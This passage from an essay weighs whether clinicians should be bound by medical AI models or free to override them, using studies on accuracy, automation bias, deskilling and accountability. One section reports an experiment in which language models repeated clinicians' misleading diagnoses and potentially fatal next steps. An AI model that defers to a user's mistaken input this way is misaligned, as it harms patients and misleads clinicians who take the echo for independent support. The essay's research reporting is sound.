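The broken leg example shows how causal knowledge can justify overriding a model. We can predict that someone in a hip cast will skip the cinema without a study of such cases, because we understand why a cast keeps people at home. Similarly, a doctor who understands why a test result is usually a bad sign may recognise a patient in whom it is harmless. But doctors often prescribe drugs without knowing why they work. Kerasidou and Kerasidou reply that medicine at least keeps trying to find the causes. That is true, but it doesn't help a patient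 whose doctor has a convincing explanation that is wrong. A causal explanation is a good reason to override a model if the explanation has proved reliable in similar cases, and a much weaker reason if it is only plausible.

### Groups and places where the model does worse

A model that is better overall can be worse for some patients. Suppose 100 of the 500 ill patients are over eighty, and Model A misses 30 of them while the clinician misses 20. Among the 400 younger patients, the model misses 20 and the clinician misses 80. If both raise false alarms about equally often, the hospital should follow the clinician for patients over eighty and the model for everybody else. Misses would fall from 50 with the model alone to 40. This exception requires no special insight at the bedside, so the hospital can write it down as a rule.

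The study *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found this kind of unevenness in models that read chest X-rays about as well as radiologists on average. According to the later review *Artificial intelligence-driven precision management of Helicobacter pylori* (2026), the models underdiagnosed women and Black patients, including Black women, and showed larger gaps between groups than radiologists did.

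A larger gap in accuracy between groups isn't always a reason to override the model. If radiologists missed 20% of illnesses in both men and women, and a model missed 5% in men and 15% in women, women could fairly complain about the gap, but they would be worse off if the radiologist overrode the model. The hospital has to compare the model with its clinicians within each group.

Testing how well a model does for a particular group of patients quickly becomes impossible as the groups get smaller. Grove and Meehl note that ten yes-or-no facts about a patient define 1,024 different groups. In a study of 10,000 patients with 500 ill, each group would contain about ten people on average, and at least half the groups would contain nobody who was ill. Alur and colleagues had this problem with only nine facts, which divided 2,893 patients into 669 groups, most with only a handful of members. So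 when a clinician believes the model does badly for patients like hers, she may be right even if no study can confirm it, but she may just as easily be wrong.

The best rule can also change when a hospital uses a model for different patients. Suppose the hospital moves Model A and the clinician from screening, where 5% of patients are ill, to a specialist clinic where 20% are, and every rate in the disagreement table stays the same. Among 10,000 clinic patients, those flagged only by the clinician would include 120 who are ill and about 590 who are not. That is about 5 false alarms for each ill patient found, compared with 23 in screening. At a harm ratio of 20, the hospital should follow the model in screening but act on an alarm from either the model or the clinician in the clinic.

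Doctors' error rates, like the model's, also change with the setting. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Radiologists who read these images during ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 96%. When radiologists read them in an experiment, their sensitivity was 84% and their specificity 67%. An AI program with a fixed threshold had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. The program therefore looked slightly better than the radiologists in ordinary screening, but those in the experiment found more cancers than it did and raised many more false alarms. A hospital that relied on the experiment would badly overestimate how often its own radiologists raise false alarms.

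Clinicians sometimes argue that they can't use a model from elsewhere because their patients are different. Grove and Meehl reply that a formula with a 20% advantage over clinicians could lose half that advantage at a new clinic and still do better. Clinicians also developed their own judgment elsewhere. Grove and Meehl recommend tallying correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred local cases. This check matters because a model's accuracy can fall at a new site. According to Yang and colleagues, the first Epic sepsis model ranked patients correctly 76% to 83% of the time in the developer's tests, but only 63% of the time in Michigan.

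### Why confidence is not enough

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule based on comparing confidence is safe in general, including one where a hospital acts on the view of whichever party, the doctor or the model, is more confident.

Peng and colleagues' theorem is about two or more judges who each estimate the probability that a patient is ill. The judges are calibrated, so of the patients a judge gives a 90% chance of being ill, 90% are ill. A fixed rule turns their estimates into a verdict. The aim is to make as few errors as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the worst judge in every possible group of patients. To meet even this low standard, a rule must always follow the same judge, except possibly when another judge is completely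 certain.

An invented group of 125 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Clinician's estimate | Model's estimate | Patients | Ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 15 | 10 |

Both judges are calibrated. Each gives a 90% chance of illness to 100 patients, of whom 90 are ill, and a 40% chance to 25 patients, of whom 10 are ill. Either judge alone would make 20 errors. The judges disagree about the 20 patients in the middle rows. Because 90% is a more confident estimate than 40%, following the more confident judge means calling all 20 ill. This rule makes 30 errors, as does averaging the two estimates. Among all the patients a judge rates at 90%, 90% are ill, but that rate does not hold among those about whom the other judge disagrees.

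Someone with this table could do far better, making only 5 errors, by calling patients ill when the two estimates match and not ill when they differ. Peng and colleagues conclude that a hospital needs data on how both judges' estimates relate to patients' outcomes. With such data, software can also learn when to hand a case to a clinician.

Combining judgments can also work without such data if the judges' errors are independent, as in the theorem that a majority of jurors is more accurate than any one of them. But a clinician's errors and a model's may be related, as different doctors' errors are. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an experiment in which 27 separately written versions of one computer program failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

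The theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee, so averaging may still work well in many hospitals. Its exception for certainty closely resembles the broken-leg case. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes. However, in the theorem a judge who is certain is always right, while a clinician can feel certain and be wrong. Even a calibrated estimate of 95% isn't enough for the guarantee.

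Amoei and colleagues propose that before hospitals adopt a language model, they collect the missing data on how often the clinician and the model are both wrong, only one is wrong, or neither is. Clinicians would record their verdict on each case before seeing the model's. The order matters because each can influence the other. In an analysis of 58 cases from one trial, a model's answer included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first.

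They suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians are both wrong more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. That seems too strict. The clinician and Model A are both wrong on 270 patients, more than three times the 85 expected if their errors were independent. Yet a hospital that rejected Model A for this reason would be left with a clinician who makes more errors of both kinds than the model does. It would do better to calculate the harm under each rule, as in the tables above.

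Either approach needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues calculate that a clinician and a model with fully independent errors would pass their test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. They know of no published table of this kind that compares unaided clinicians with a language model on a hospital's own patients.

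## What happens when clinicians override a model, and when they do not

A clinician who has information the model lacks still has to use it well. The third premise of the argument for deference is that clinicians who are free to override a better model will do so too often or in the wrong cases. Researchers have mostly tested this with experiments in which people see a model's answer before giving their own.

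If clinicians who can override a model end up less accurate than the model, their overrides must have introduced more errors than they corrected. Accepting the model's mistakes can't make them less accurate than the model, though it does mean they miss chances to improve on it.

### People with a model, compared with the model alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

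Overall, the human-AI hybrids did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Where the AI was better, the hybrids fell short of it by 0.54 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized difference, but where people were better, the hybrids beat them by 0.46.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study, which used the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for both.

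| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

When people overrode the AI on hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected, by four per 100 reviews. On the bird task, they corrected far more errors than they introduced. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. If that is true of medicine, clinicians' overrides will be least reliable on the tasks where the model outperforms them, which are the only tasks where the argument for deference applies.

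The experiments varied enormously, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital. It is also no reason to withhold a model from clinicians. Where the AI was better than people, people working with it still beat people working alone by 0.74 standard deviations. A hospital that can't or won't make its model's decisions binding should therefore expect clinicians to do better with the model than without it.

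Most of these experiments predate modern language models. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The agents included 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, they trailed the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage, but such mistakes are unlikely to have reproduced the pattern that the same team had earlier found by hand.

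The medical evidence is similar but weaker. At least 20 of the original 106 experiments were medical, according to Medical Economics. It also describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that clinicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. That is a milder result than Vaccaro and colleagues', because clinicians would also do no better than the AI if their good and bad overrides cancelled out. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same review, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently beat the model alone, and called the evidence highly uncertain.

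### Thirty cases and no answers

The participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis. In a typical study, people attended one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without finding out whether they were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants the correct answers as they went along, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed.

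Combinations of a person and an AI tended to do better in the studies with feedback. When people received both the AI's explanations and the correct answers, the combination beat the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.3 standard deviations. When they received explanations without the correct answers, it did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. An explanation may make any answer more persuasive, and people can learn which explanations to believe only by seeing how the cases turn out.

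This result is hopeful but tentative, because it depends on few studies, the margin of error for the gain includes zero, and no study compared otherwise identical groups with and without feedback. In practice, clinicians also get feedback unevenly. A radiologist who accepts a false alarm finds out when the biopsy comes back clear. If she rejects a correct alarm, she may not find out for years, and by then the patient may be seeing another doctor. She could therefore learn from experience that the model raises too many alarms without ever learning which of her rejections were mistakes.

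Few studies have tracked what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians using AI. Of the 26 about treatment, only four judged the collaboration by patients' outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths in hospital. Of the 67 diagnosis studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone, so the other 31 can't show whether clinicians' overrides helped. Zeltzer and colleagues studied real visits, but they couldn't tell how often physicians had read the system's advice before departing from it.

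### Overriding too often

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate. In their *JAMA* essay, Emanuel and his co-authors give it as one reason hybrids fall short. According to Medical Economics, they report that about 75% of studies on the subject have found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

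In a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, an AI was better than 78% of them at ranking patients by risk, yet giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. In a keynote described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI's output less weight than it deserved, which he calls automation neglect. It needn't involve any distaste for machines, because a radiologist who trusts her own eyes too much would probably neglect a colleague's opinion too.

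Clinicians may also lose trust in a model too quickly. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw the AI make errors, even though it was performing as well as expected. A model that is right 95% of the time will be wrong in about one case in 20, and a clinician who ignores its advice after the first mistake loses the benefit of its correct answers in later cases.

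The most quoted figures on overriding come from software that warns doctors about risky prescriptions. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that clinicians override between 46% and 96% of these alerts, depending on the study. These rates alone aren't strong evidence for premise 3, because a doctor with perfect judgment could also override most alerts. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alerts warn of a real danger. A doctor who overrides exactly the 900 needless ones has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who dismisses nine alerts in ten without reading them has the same rate, but leaves about 90 patients in danger.

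Premise 3 is also about models that do less harm than clinicians. Most alerts have never had to meet that standard, and we learn little about how a clinician would treat a good model from seeing her ignore a poor alert.

Singh and colleagues distinguish five reasons for overriding a recommendation, using the example of a drug for heart failure:

- The clinician has case knowledge, perhaps because the patient has admitted to not taking his tablets.
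- She has the same facts as the model but judges them differently, as when an experienced doctor thinks the patient's potassium is too high for the drug.
- She agrees with the recommendation but has no time to explain the drug at this visit.
- Her clinic's rules require a cardiologist's approval first.
- She has never started a patient on this drug and doesn't trust herself to do it safely.

Only the first two involve disagreement with the model about the patient. Counting the others as errors of judgment would make clinicians seem worse at choosing when to override than they are. Forcing the last clinician to follow the model could be dangerous because, even if the recommendation is right, she may be the wrong person to carry it out without help.

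Acceptance can be just as hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues imagine another clinician who accepts 95% of all recommendations, so you can learn almost nothing from her agreement about whether a particular one is good. They work for a company, Altitude, that wants its software to learn from overrides, and they have not yet reported how well their scheme works. But their distinctions are useful even if the software fails.

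### Departing from a dosing rule

Warfarin dosing is one of the few areas with evidence about what happens to patients when clinicians depart from a simple rule. The drug prevents strokes in people with atrial fibrillation, a common heart rhythm disorder. Too little leaves them at risk of a clot, and too much can make them bleed. Clinicians therefore test how quickly the patient's blood clots and adjust the dose to keep the result, called the INR, between 2 and 3.

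The organisers of RE-LY, a large international trial, gave clinicians an algorithm for adjusting warfarin doses. It recommended leaving the dose alone when the INR, a measure of how long blood takes to clot, was in range and otherwise changing the weekly dose by 10% to 15%. *Variation in warfarin dose adjustment practice is responsible for differences* (2012) compared the doses of 6,022 patients at 912 centres with the algorithm's recommendations. For each additional 10% of doses that matched, a centre's patients spent about 6% more of their time in range. They also had 8% fewer strokes, other serious clots and major bleeds, with a margin of error from 15% fewer to no difference.

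This may not directly measure the harm from overriding, because the researchers couldn't verify whether clinicians had used the algorithm at all. A clinician who gave a different dose might never have looked at the algorithm's recommendation. Well-run centres may also dose sensibly and look after their patients better in other ways.

Good INR control could also be partly a cause of following the algorithm, rather than a result of it. When a patient's INR is in range, the algorithm recommends doing nothing, and most clinicians would do nothing anyway. A centre with stable patients will therefore appear to follow the algorithm more closely than one with difficult patients. *Examining warfarin dosing decisions to improve anticoagulation management* gives some support to this possibility. At five US Veterans Health Administration sites, clinicians departed from an algorithm at 45% of appointments,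 and 78% of those departures followed an out-of-range result.

The same study contains evidence for premise 3. Each site departed from the algorithm in its own consistent way. Some, for instance, were especially likely to change the dose for a single day. If clinicians were responding to what they knew about individual patients, we would have less reason to expect such consistency within each site. Local habit seems a more likely explanation for much of it, unless the sites treated very different patients.

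In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) returned to the RE-LY patients with a model trained on 22,502 patients from three other trials. Each 10% increase in dosing consistent with the new model was associated with 11% fewer strokes, clots and major bleeds, compared with 10% fewer for a simple set of dosing rules, so the model had almost no advantage. Because these are largely the same patients, the new analysis can't rule out the alternative explanations for the earlier result. But Petch and colleagues also cite studies in which clinicians kept patients in range for longer with a dosing algorithm than without one, which makes it more plausible that the algorithm itself helps.

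### Overriding too seldom

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. Researchers study it by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians from 13 US states assessed patients with sudden breathing failure. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, reports that their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. They regained little of that accuracy when they were shown which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used.

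A model without the planted bias raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the same experiment. On those figures, a model would make clinicians less accurate overall if its advice were as bad as the biased model's for more than about a fifth of their patients. Few hospitals would knowingly keep such a model, but one that worked well on average could still be that unreliable for a particular group of patients.

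Training is one possible remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Each worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a language model. Half had access to accurate advice on every case. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases.

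In one of these, a 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that worsened during the day. Her blood contained antibodies typical of myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerves and muscles. The AI's advice named a different disease, ALS, and cited a muscle test result that did not appear in the case.

Bihorac reports that physicians with access to the flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a score for diagnostic reasoning, and the others averaged 84.9%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the gap on the other three must have been about 23 points. Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial also didn't include physicians without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

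Half the advice in one group was wrong, far more than anyone would expect from a good model. These experiments are therefore poor evidence of how often automation bias will harm patients, but much better evidence of how much a clinician's review helps when the model fails. Many people defend the clinician's final say as protection against these failures. In both experiments it protected patients only partly, but making the model binding would have removed even that protection.

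Asking clinicians to record their own judgment before seeing the AI's doesn't reliably solve the problem. In another experiment that Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their judgment first did not make them more accurate overall.

### When the clinician's opinion changes the model's

Unlike the models discussed so far, a language model can change its answer in response to what a doctor tells it. If she shares her view before asking for its answer, it may repeat that view, and she may mistake the repetition for independent support.

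Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how clinicians' input affects models' diagnoses, using 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran 21 versions of eight models on each case alone, then added a clinician's written list of possible diagnoses and next steps, instructing the models to still do their own analysis. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often when given an expert's list, which always contained it, and 5.4 points less often when given a misleading list, which left it out.

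Together, those averages suggest that a clinician should share her opinion with the model if her list contains the right diagnosis more than about a fifth of the time. But Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain is only the model repeating what she wrote. She gains little from hearing her own correct diagnosis again. When her list omits the right diagnosis, the model may be her best chance of hearing it, but sharing the list makes the model less likely to mention it.

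The misleading lists also recommended next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest but that could harm the patient. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps that independent clinicians rated as potentially fatal. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, GPT-5 on its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting repeated 11.1%. Newer models may do better still.

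Software could prevent much of this. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the runs, which cut the share of potentially fatal steps that remained from 32.1% to 5.3%. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure of her opinion also restored the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models they tried it on.

These were simulations, and nobody acted on the advice. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 US physicians, it seemed to matter less whether the AI or the physician gave an opinion first. Bihorac reports that the physicians' reasoning scores averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physicians did, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

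Steering makes it harder to measure how well clinicians override models. If a doctor's mistake has steered the model to the same wrong diagnosis, there is no disagreement, and the hospital's records will show two opinions in favour of that diagnosis. A low override rate could then mean that clinicians trust the model, or that they have steered its output towards their own view.

### Losing the skill to disagree

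Deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice, could make clinicians worse at judging when to override a model the longer they work with it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out these growths on the screen. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, when doctors used AI for only some patients, the rate among those examined without it was 22.4%.

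A fall of six points is worrying, because an adenoma that nobody sees stays in the bowel. But the study compared different patients at different times. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate without AI. Either the loss of skill was greater than the help from AI, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill that takes years to build. The doctors may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out, and had trouble dropping it when the software was off.

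Strong and colleagues found that few of the 140 studies they reviewed raised deskilling and that none had evaluated it systematically over time.

Students may never acquire the skill at all, but the one experiment Bihorac describes gives less cause for concern. Researchers in China gave some medical students an AI that supplied answers and others an AI that only asked them to explain their reasoning. A week after the researchers withdrew these tools, the students tackled one difficult case. Of those who had started with the questioning AI, 24.6% got it right, compared with 14.4% of those who could ask for answers and 9% of those who had worked without AI. This suggests that students learned least from working alone, though a single case is limited evidence.

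If deskilling is real, it weakens the case for letting clinicians override models freely, because they would lose the ability to recognise when an exception is needed. Their unaided accuracy would also fall, making the model look better by comparison even if it hadn't improved.

Doctors' loss of skill weakens the case for supervision. A hospital might accept a less reliable model because a clinician checks every result, but a doctor who can no longer find an adenoma by herself can't notice that the software has missed one. The check could deteriorate for years without any change in the hospital's rules.

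This supports making a model's verdicts binding less than it might seem to, because clinicians who only carry out the model's decisions would get even less practice for the days when it is unavailable.

### What this means for premise 3

Clinicians can override a model both too often when it is right and too rarely when it is wrong. Suppose a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor overrides it in 30 of those and in 60 of the 900 where it is right. She leaves 70 errors uncorrected and adds 60, for a total of 130. If she comes to trust the model more and halves both kinds of override, the total falls to 115. If she becomes more sceptical and doubles both, it rises to 160. Trusting the model more can bring her total close to its 100 errors, but to get below 100 she would have to get better at recognising which cases the model has wrong.

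The evidence suggests that many clinicians are in this doctor's position. It gives more support to the second half of premise 3, about overriding in the wrong cases, than to the first. Clinicians gave too little weight to a good model in the X-ray study and too much to a bad one in Jabbour's, so their trust doesn't seem to match the model's reliability very closely.

But the premise is too strong in saying what clinicians *will* do. The experiments mostly tested people who were new to the model and never learned how their cases turned out. They also mostly measured accuracy rather than harm. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it may be worth keeping a person involved who lowers average accuracy if she prevents rare but very serious errors. To establish premise 3 for its own staff, a hospital would have to compare the harm to similar patients when clinicians may override the model and when they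 may not, which none of the studies described here did.

Until someone does, premise 3 is a reasonable starting assumption for narrow tasks on which the model is clearly better and clinicians rarely learn of their mistakes. The premise is much weaker where clinicians get prompt feedback, or where the model often lacks facts they have. A clinician who accepts the premise also has a reason to doubt her next override.

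## The argument that doctors must not become executors of a model's verdicts

Suppose a hospital requires its surgeons to follow a model that recommends cancer treatments. One surgeon thinks one of her patients would do better without the operation the model recommends, but she has to perform it anyway. She has become an executor of the model's verdict, because she carries out a decision she didn't make and isn't allowed to change.

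Many doctors would think this wrong even if the model does less harm than surgeons on average. If they are right, the fifth premise of the argument for compulsion is false, because taking away clinicians' final say does a serious wrong besides any damage to patients' health. But they could be objecting to different wrongs. Perhaps nobody can answer to the patient for the operation, or perhaps the patient doesn't want what the model is trying to achieve. The hospital may have wronged the surgeon by making her act against her professional judgment, or it may have forgotten how much she does for patients apart from choosing their treatment. A hospital could resolve one of these complaints without resolving the others.

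### Someone has to answer for the decision

In October 2026 the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman published a commentary on AI in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can already match or outperform doctors at some tasks, such as diagnosing patients from written records. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes their view that the clinician's enduring role is accountability, which means accepting the risk of acting under uncertainty and answering for what follows. Applied to binding verdicts, their view supports this argument:

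1. Somebody must answer to the patient for every serious medical decision, by giving reasons for it and taking responsibility if it goes badly.
2. A model can't do this.
3. A clinician can do it only for a decision that she has thought through and could have made differently.

So the clinician must have the final say.

Parsons and Rodman support the second premise by arguing that an AI system has nothing to lose. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) makes the more ambitious claim that only a conscious being that understands right and wrong can bear moral responsibility. The argument doesn't need a theory of machine consciousness, though. If a hospital switched a model off after a disaster, nobody would feel that the model had answered to the patient's family.

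The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises, because the person who answers for a decision need not be the clinician at the bedside. A medical director who studied the trials, chose the model and ordered surgeons to follow it has thought the policy through and could have chosen another. She can tell a patient that surgeons who overrode the model harmed more people than the model did. That is a respectable reason for a diagnosis, much like a doctor's reason for trusting a laboratory's blood count over her own impression. It is a weaker reason for an operation, because the patient may want to know why the operation suits her, and the director has never met her.

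A more serious objection is that a doctor taking responsibility for a worse decision doesn't help the patient. In the earlier example, letting clinicians override the model leads to 20 more deaths than always following it, and doctors who made those decisions themselves could answer for the deaths. An honest explanation matters a lot to a bereaved family, but few families would have accepted a higher risk of death to get one.

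Parsons and Rodman reply that accountability improves decisions. They argue that having to account for the outcome changes how a clinician compares her options, while an AI system has no stake in it. If she expects to see the patient again, she also considers which choices would preserve their relationship if things went badly. This is plausible, and it exposes a weakness in many comparisons between doctors and models. Doctors who diagnose journal cases or interview actors don't have to answer for their mistakes, so they may be less careful than usual. But the physicians in Zeltzer and colleagues' study were treating real patients, and the raters still preferred the AI system's advice overall. Accountability can also make decisions worse, as when a doctor who fears a lawsuit orders tests that her patient would rather avoid.

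The argument is most convincing against a hospital that makes a model's verdicts binding and then expects the surgeon to answer for them. She would take the blame for someone else's decision, and any explanation she gave the patient would be either the hospital's or an account of why she disagreed.

A clinician can be answerable in name only, even if she keeps the final say. Parsons and Rodman think she owns a decision only if she "still reasons about the decision" and has a stake in how it turns out. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite work by Rosenbacke and others, who found that clinicians tend to accept an AI's agreement uncritically. They estimated that this leads to false confirmation, in which the clinician and the AI agree on a wrong answer, in 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate each of them is. Seeing the AI's reasoning made little difference. Having the final say doesn't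 protect against these errors, because the clinician already agrees with the AI.

Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026) quotes a related worry that Robert Wachter discussed with Michelle Mello, who studies health law at Stanford. Mello asked whether it is fair to make a physician the human in the loop when an AI has been right the last 20 times and then goes wrong. Twenty correct answers should not reassure the physician much, because a model that is wrong in 5% of cases, with independent errors, would give 20 correct answers in a row about 36% of the time. But few people could check the twenty-first answer as carefully as the first. A hospital that wants its doctors to answer for their decisions therefore has to give them time to think about each case and the authority to reject the model's answer.

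### The best treatment depends on what the patient wants

A doctor who has the correct diagnosis still has to decide what to do about it. The medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino divided clinical judgment into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues, who build on his work, accept that AI helps with the second question by setting out possible treatments. But they argue that the third takes practical wisdom, because somebody has to fit the evidence to the patient's values and circumstances.

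Parsons and Rodman make a similar point about medical evidence. Guidelines and trials mostly reflect the kinds of people researchers have studied, but real patients often have several illnesses at once, difficult lives, or goals that differ from the outcome the trial measured. A drug that lengthens life by a few months may be wrong for someone who mainly wants to be well enough to stay at home.

Many people conclude from this that a doctor shouldn't have to follow a model, because she can find out what the patient wants, while the model can't find this out or won't give it enough weight. Bjerring and Busch's commitment to patient-centred medicine also makes them uneasy about deferring to a superior system. One possible reason is that a doctor may not know why a model recommends a treatment. She then can't tell the patient whether it was chosen to prolong life or to reduce days in hospital,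 so the patient can't judge whether that goal matches his own.

But if the patient's wishes are what matter, the patient should have the final say, rather than the doctor. Suppose a model recommends surgery to 100 people with the same cancer, because surgery gives them the best chance of living another five years. Thirty would rather avoid it, even if they die sooner. If surgeons must operate on all 100, then 30 people have an operation they didn't want. If surgeons may override the model based on their own impression of each patient, they might spare 20 of those 30 but also withhold surgery from 7 of the 70 who wanted it. That leaves 17 people with the wrong treatment. If the surgeons explain the options and each patient decides, the number could be close to zero, without any surgeon overriding the model on her own authority.

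Doctors, too, have a history of deciding for patients. Omeljančiuk and colleagues note that the modern emphasis on patients' autonomy developed as an alternative to medical paternalism. A patient who doesn't want an operation has the same complaint whether a model or a surgeon decides she should have it.

The patient's right to refuse doesn't fully solve the problem, however, because it doesn't help him get care that a binding verdict denies him. Suppose a man is denied a biopsy because his risk of cancer is too low, but he dreads cancer enough to want one anyway. He needs a doctor with the authority to arrange it. Doctors may reasonably turn down some requests, including those that would use up scarce resources or do clear harm. But where they would normally agree, a binding verdict against treatment takes a choice away from the patient as well as from the doctor. This is the best reason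 to think that patient-centred care requires some freedom for doctors.

Many patients also need help working out what they want. The physician John Lantos describes being a patient after a heart monitor recorded several runs of ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm. He wondered whether he was going to die. His cardiologists offered a pacemaker, an implanted defibrillator or medication, and one told him that he was in "an evidence-free zone". A model with a better diagnostic record could not have told him which option to prefer, since nobody disputed the diagnosis and there was no evidence to decide between the treatments.

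However, Lantos recalls that the specialists presented these options "without much clarity about which was right for me", and he also consulted ChatGPT. His case is good evidence that a patient can need help with such a choice, but it gives little reason to think that doctors reliably provide it. Hospitals can't assume that models will do better either, since the models Basu tested responded only modestly to patients' wishes.

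### A doctor's commitment to use her own judgment

The objections so far concern what the patient loses, but Omeljančiuk and colleagues also defend the doctor's own position, drawing on Pellegrino's idea of an "act of profession". A person who becomes a doctor publicly commits to using her knowledge for the good of the sick, and she keeps that commitment by exercising her clinical judgment. If a hospital makes her perform an operation that she believes will harm the patient, it makes her break that commitment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues therefore want hospitals to give clinical judgment priority over AI outputs, leave authority with clinicians and never force them to automate a decision. They also want clinicians to be able to trace and explain an AI's outputs, and to tell patients about its use.

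Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that a clinician fails professionally if she declines, without justification, to use a tool that the evidence shows reduces errors at some task. A clinician is committed to the patient's good, and her own judgment is valuable because it serves that good. A surgeon with strong evidence that she is usually wrong when she disagrees with the model might therefore better keep that commitment by deferring.

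An objector can also point out that protocols already bind doctors. A surgeon may not skip the sponge count at the end of an operation, even if she remembers removing them all. A hospital can forbid doctors to exceed a maximum dose of a dangerous drug. These rules override clinicians' judgment, and few people think they turn doctors into executors. If a committee's rule may bind a surgeon, it is hard to see why a better-tested rule from a model may not.

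One difference is that doctors can usually see the reason for a protocol. The purpose of a sponge count is obvious, so a surgeon who has to abandon it because the patient is bleeding to death knows what she is risking. She may have no idea what she is risking when she departs from a model whose reasoning she can't follow. This is a good reason to design models to give explanations, if the explanations are accurate. But it could also be a reason for her to depart from a model less often than from a protocol.

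The number of decisions doctors lose matters more. A surgeon who has to count sponges still decides whether to operate, and how. A model that issued a binding diagnosis and treatment for every patient would leave her almost nothing to decide. Char and colleagues suggest that AI could turn doctors' gradual loss of autonomy into a different kind of problem. The comparison with protocols is therefore a good answer to someone who objects to one binding verdict on one kind of scan, but a weak defence of making every verdict binding.

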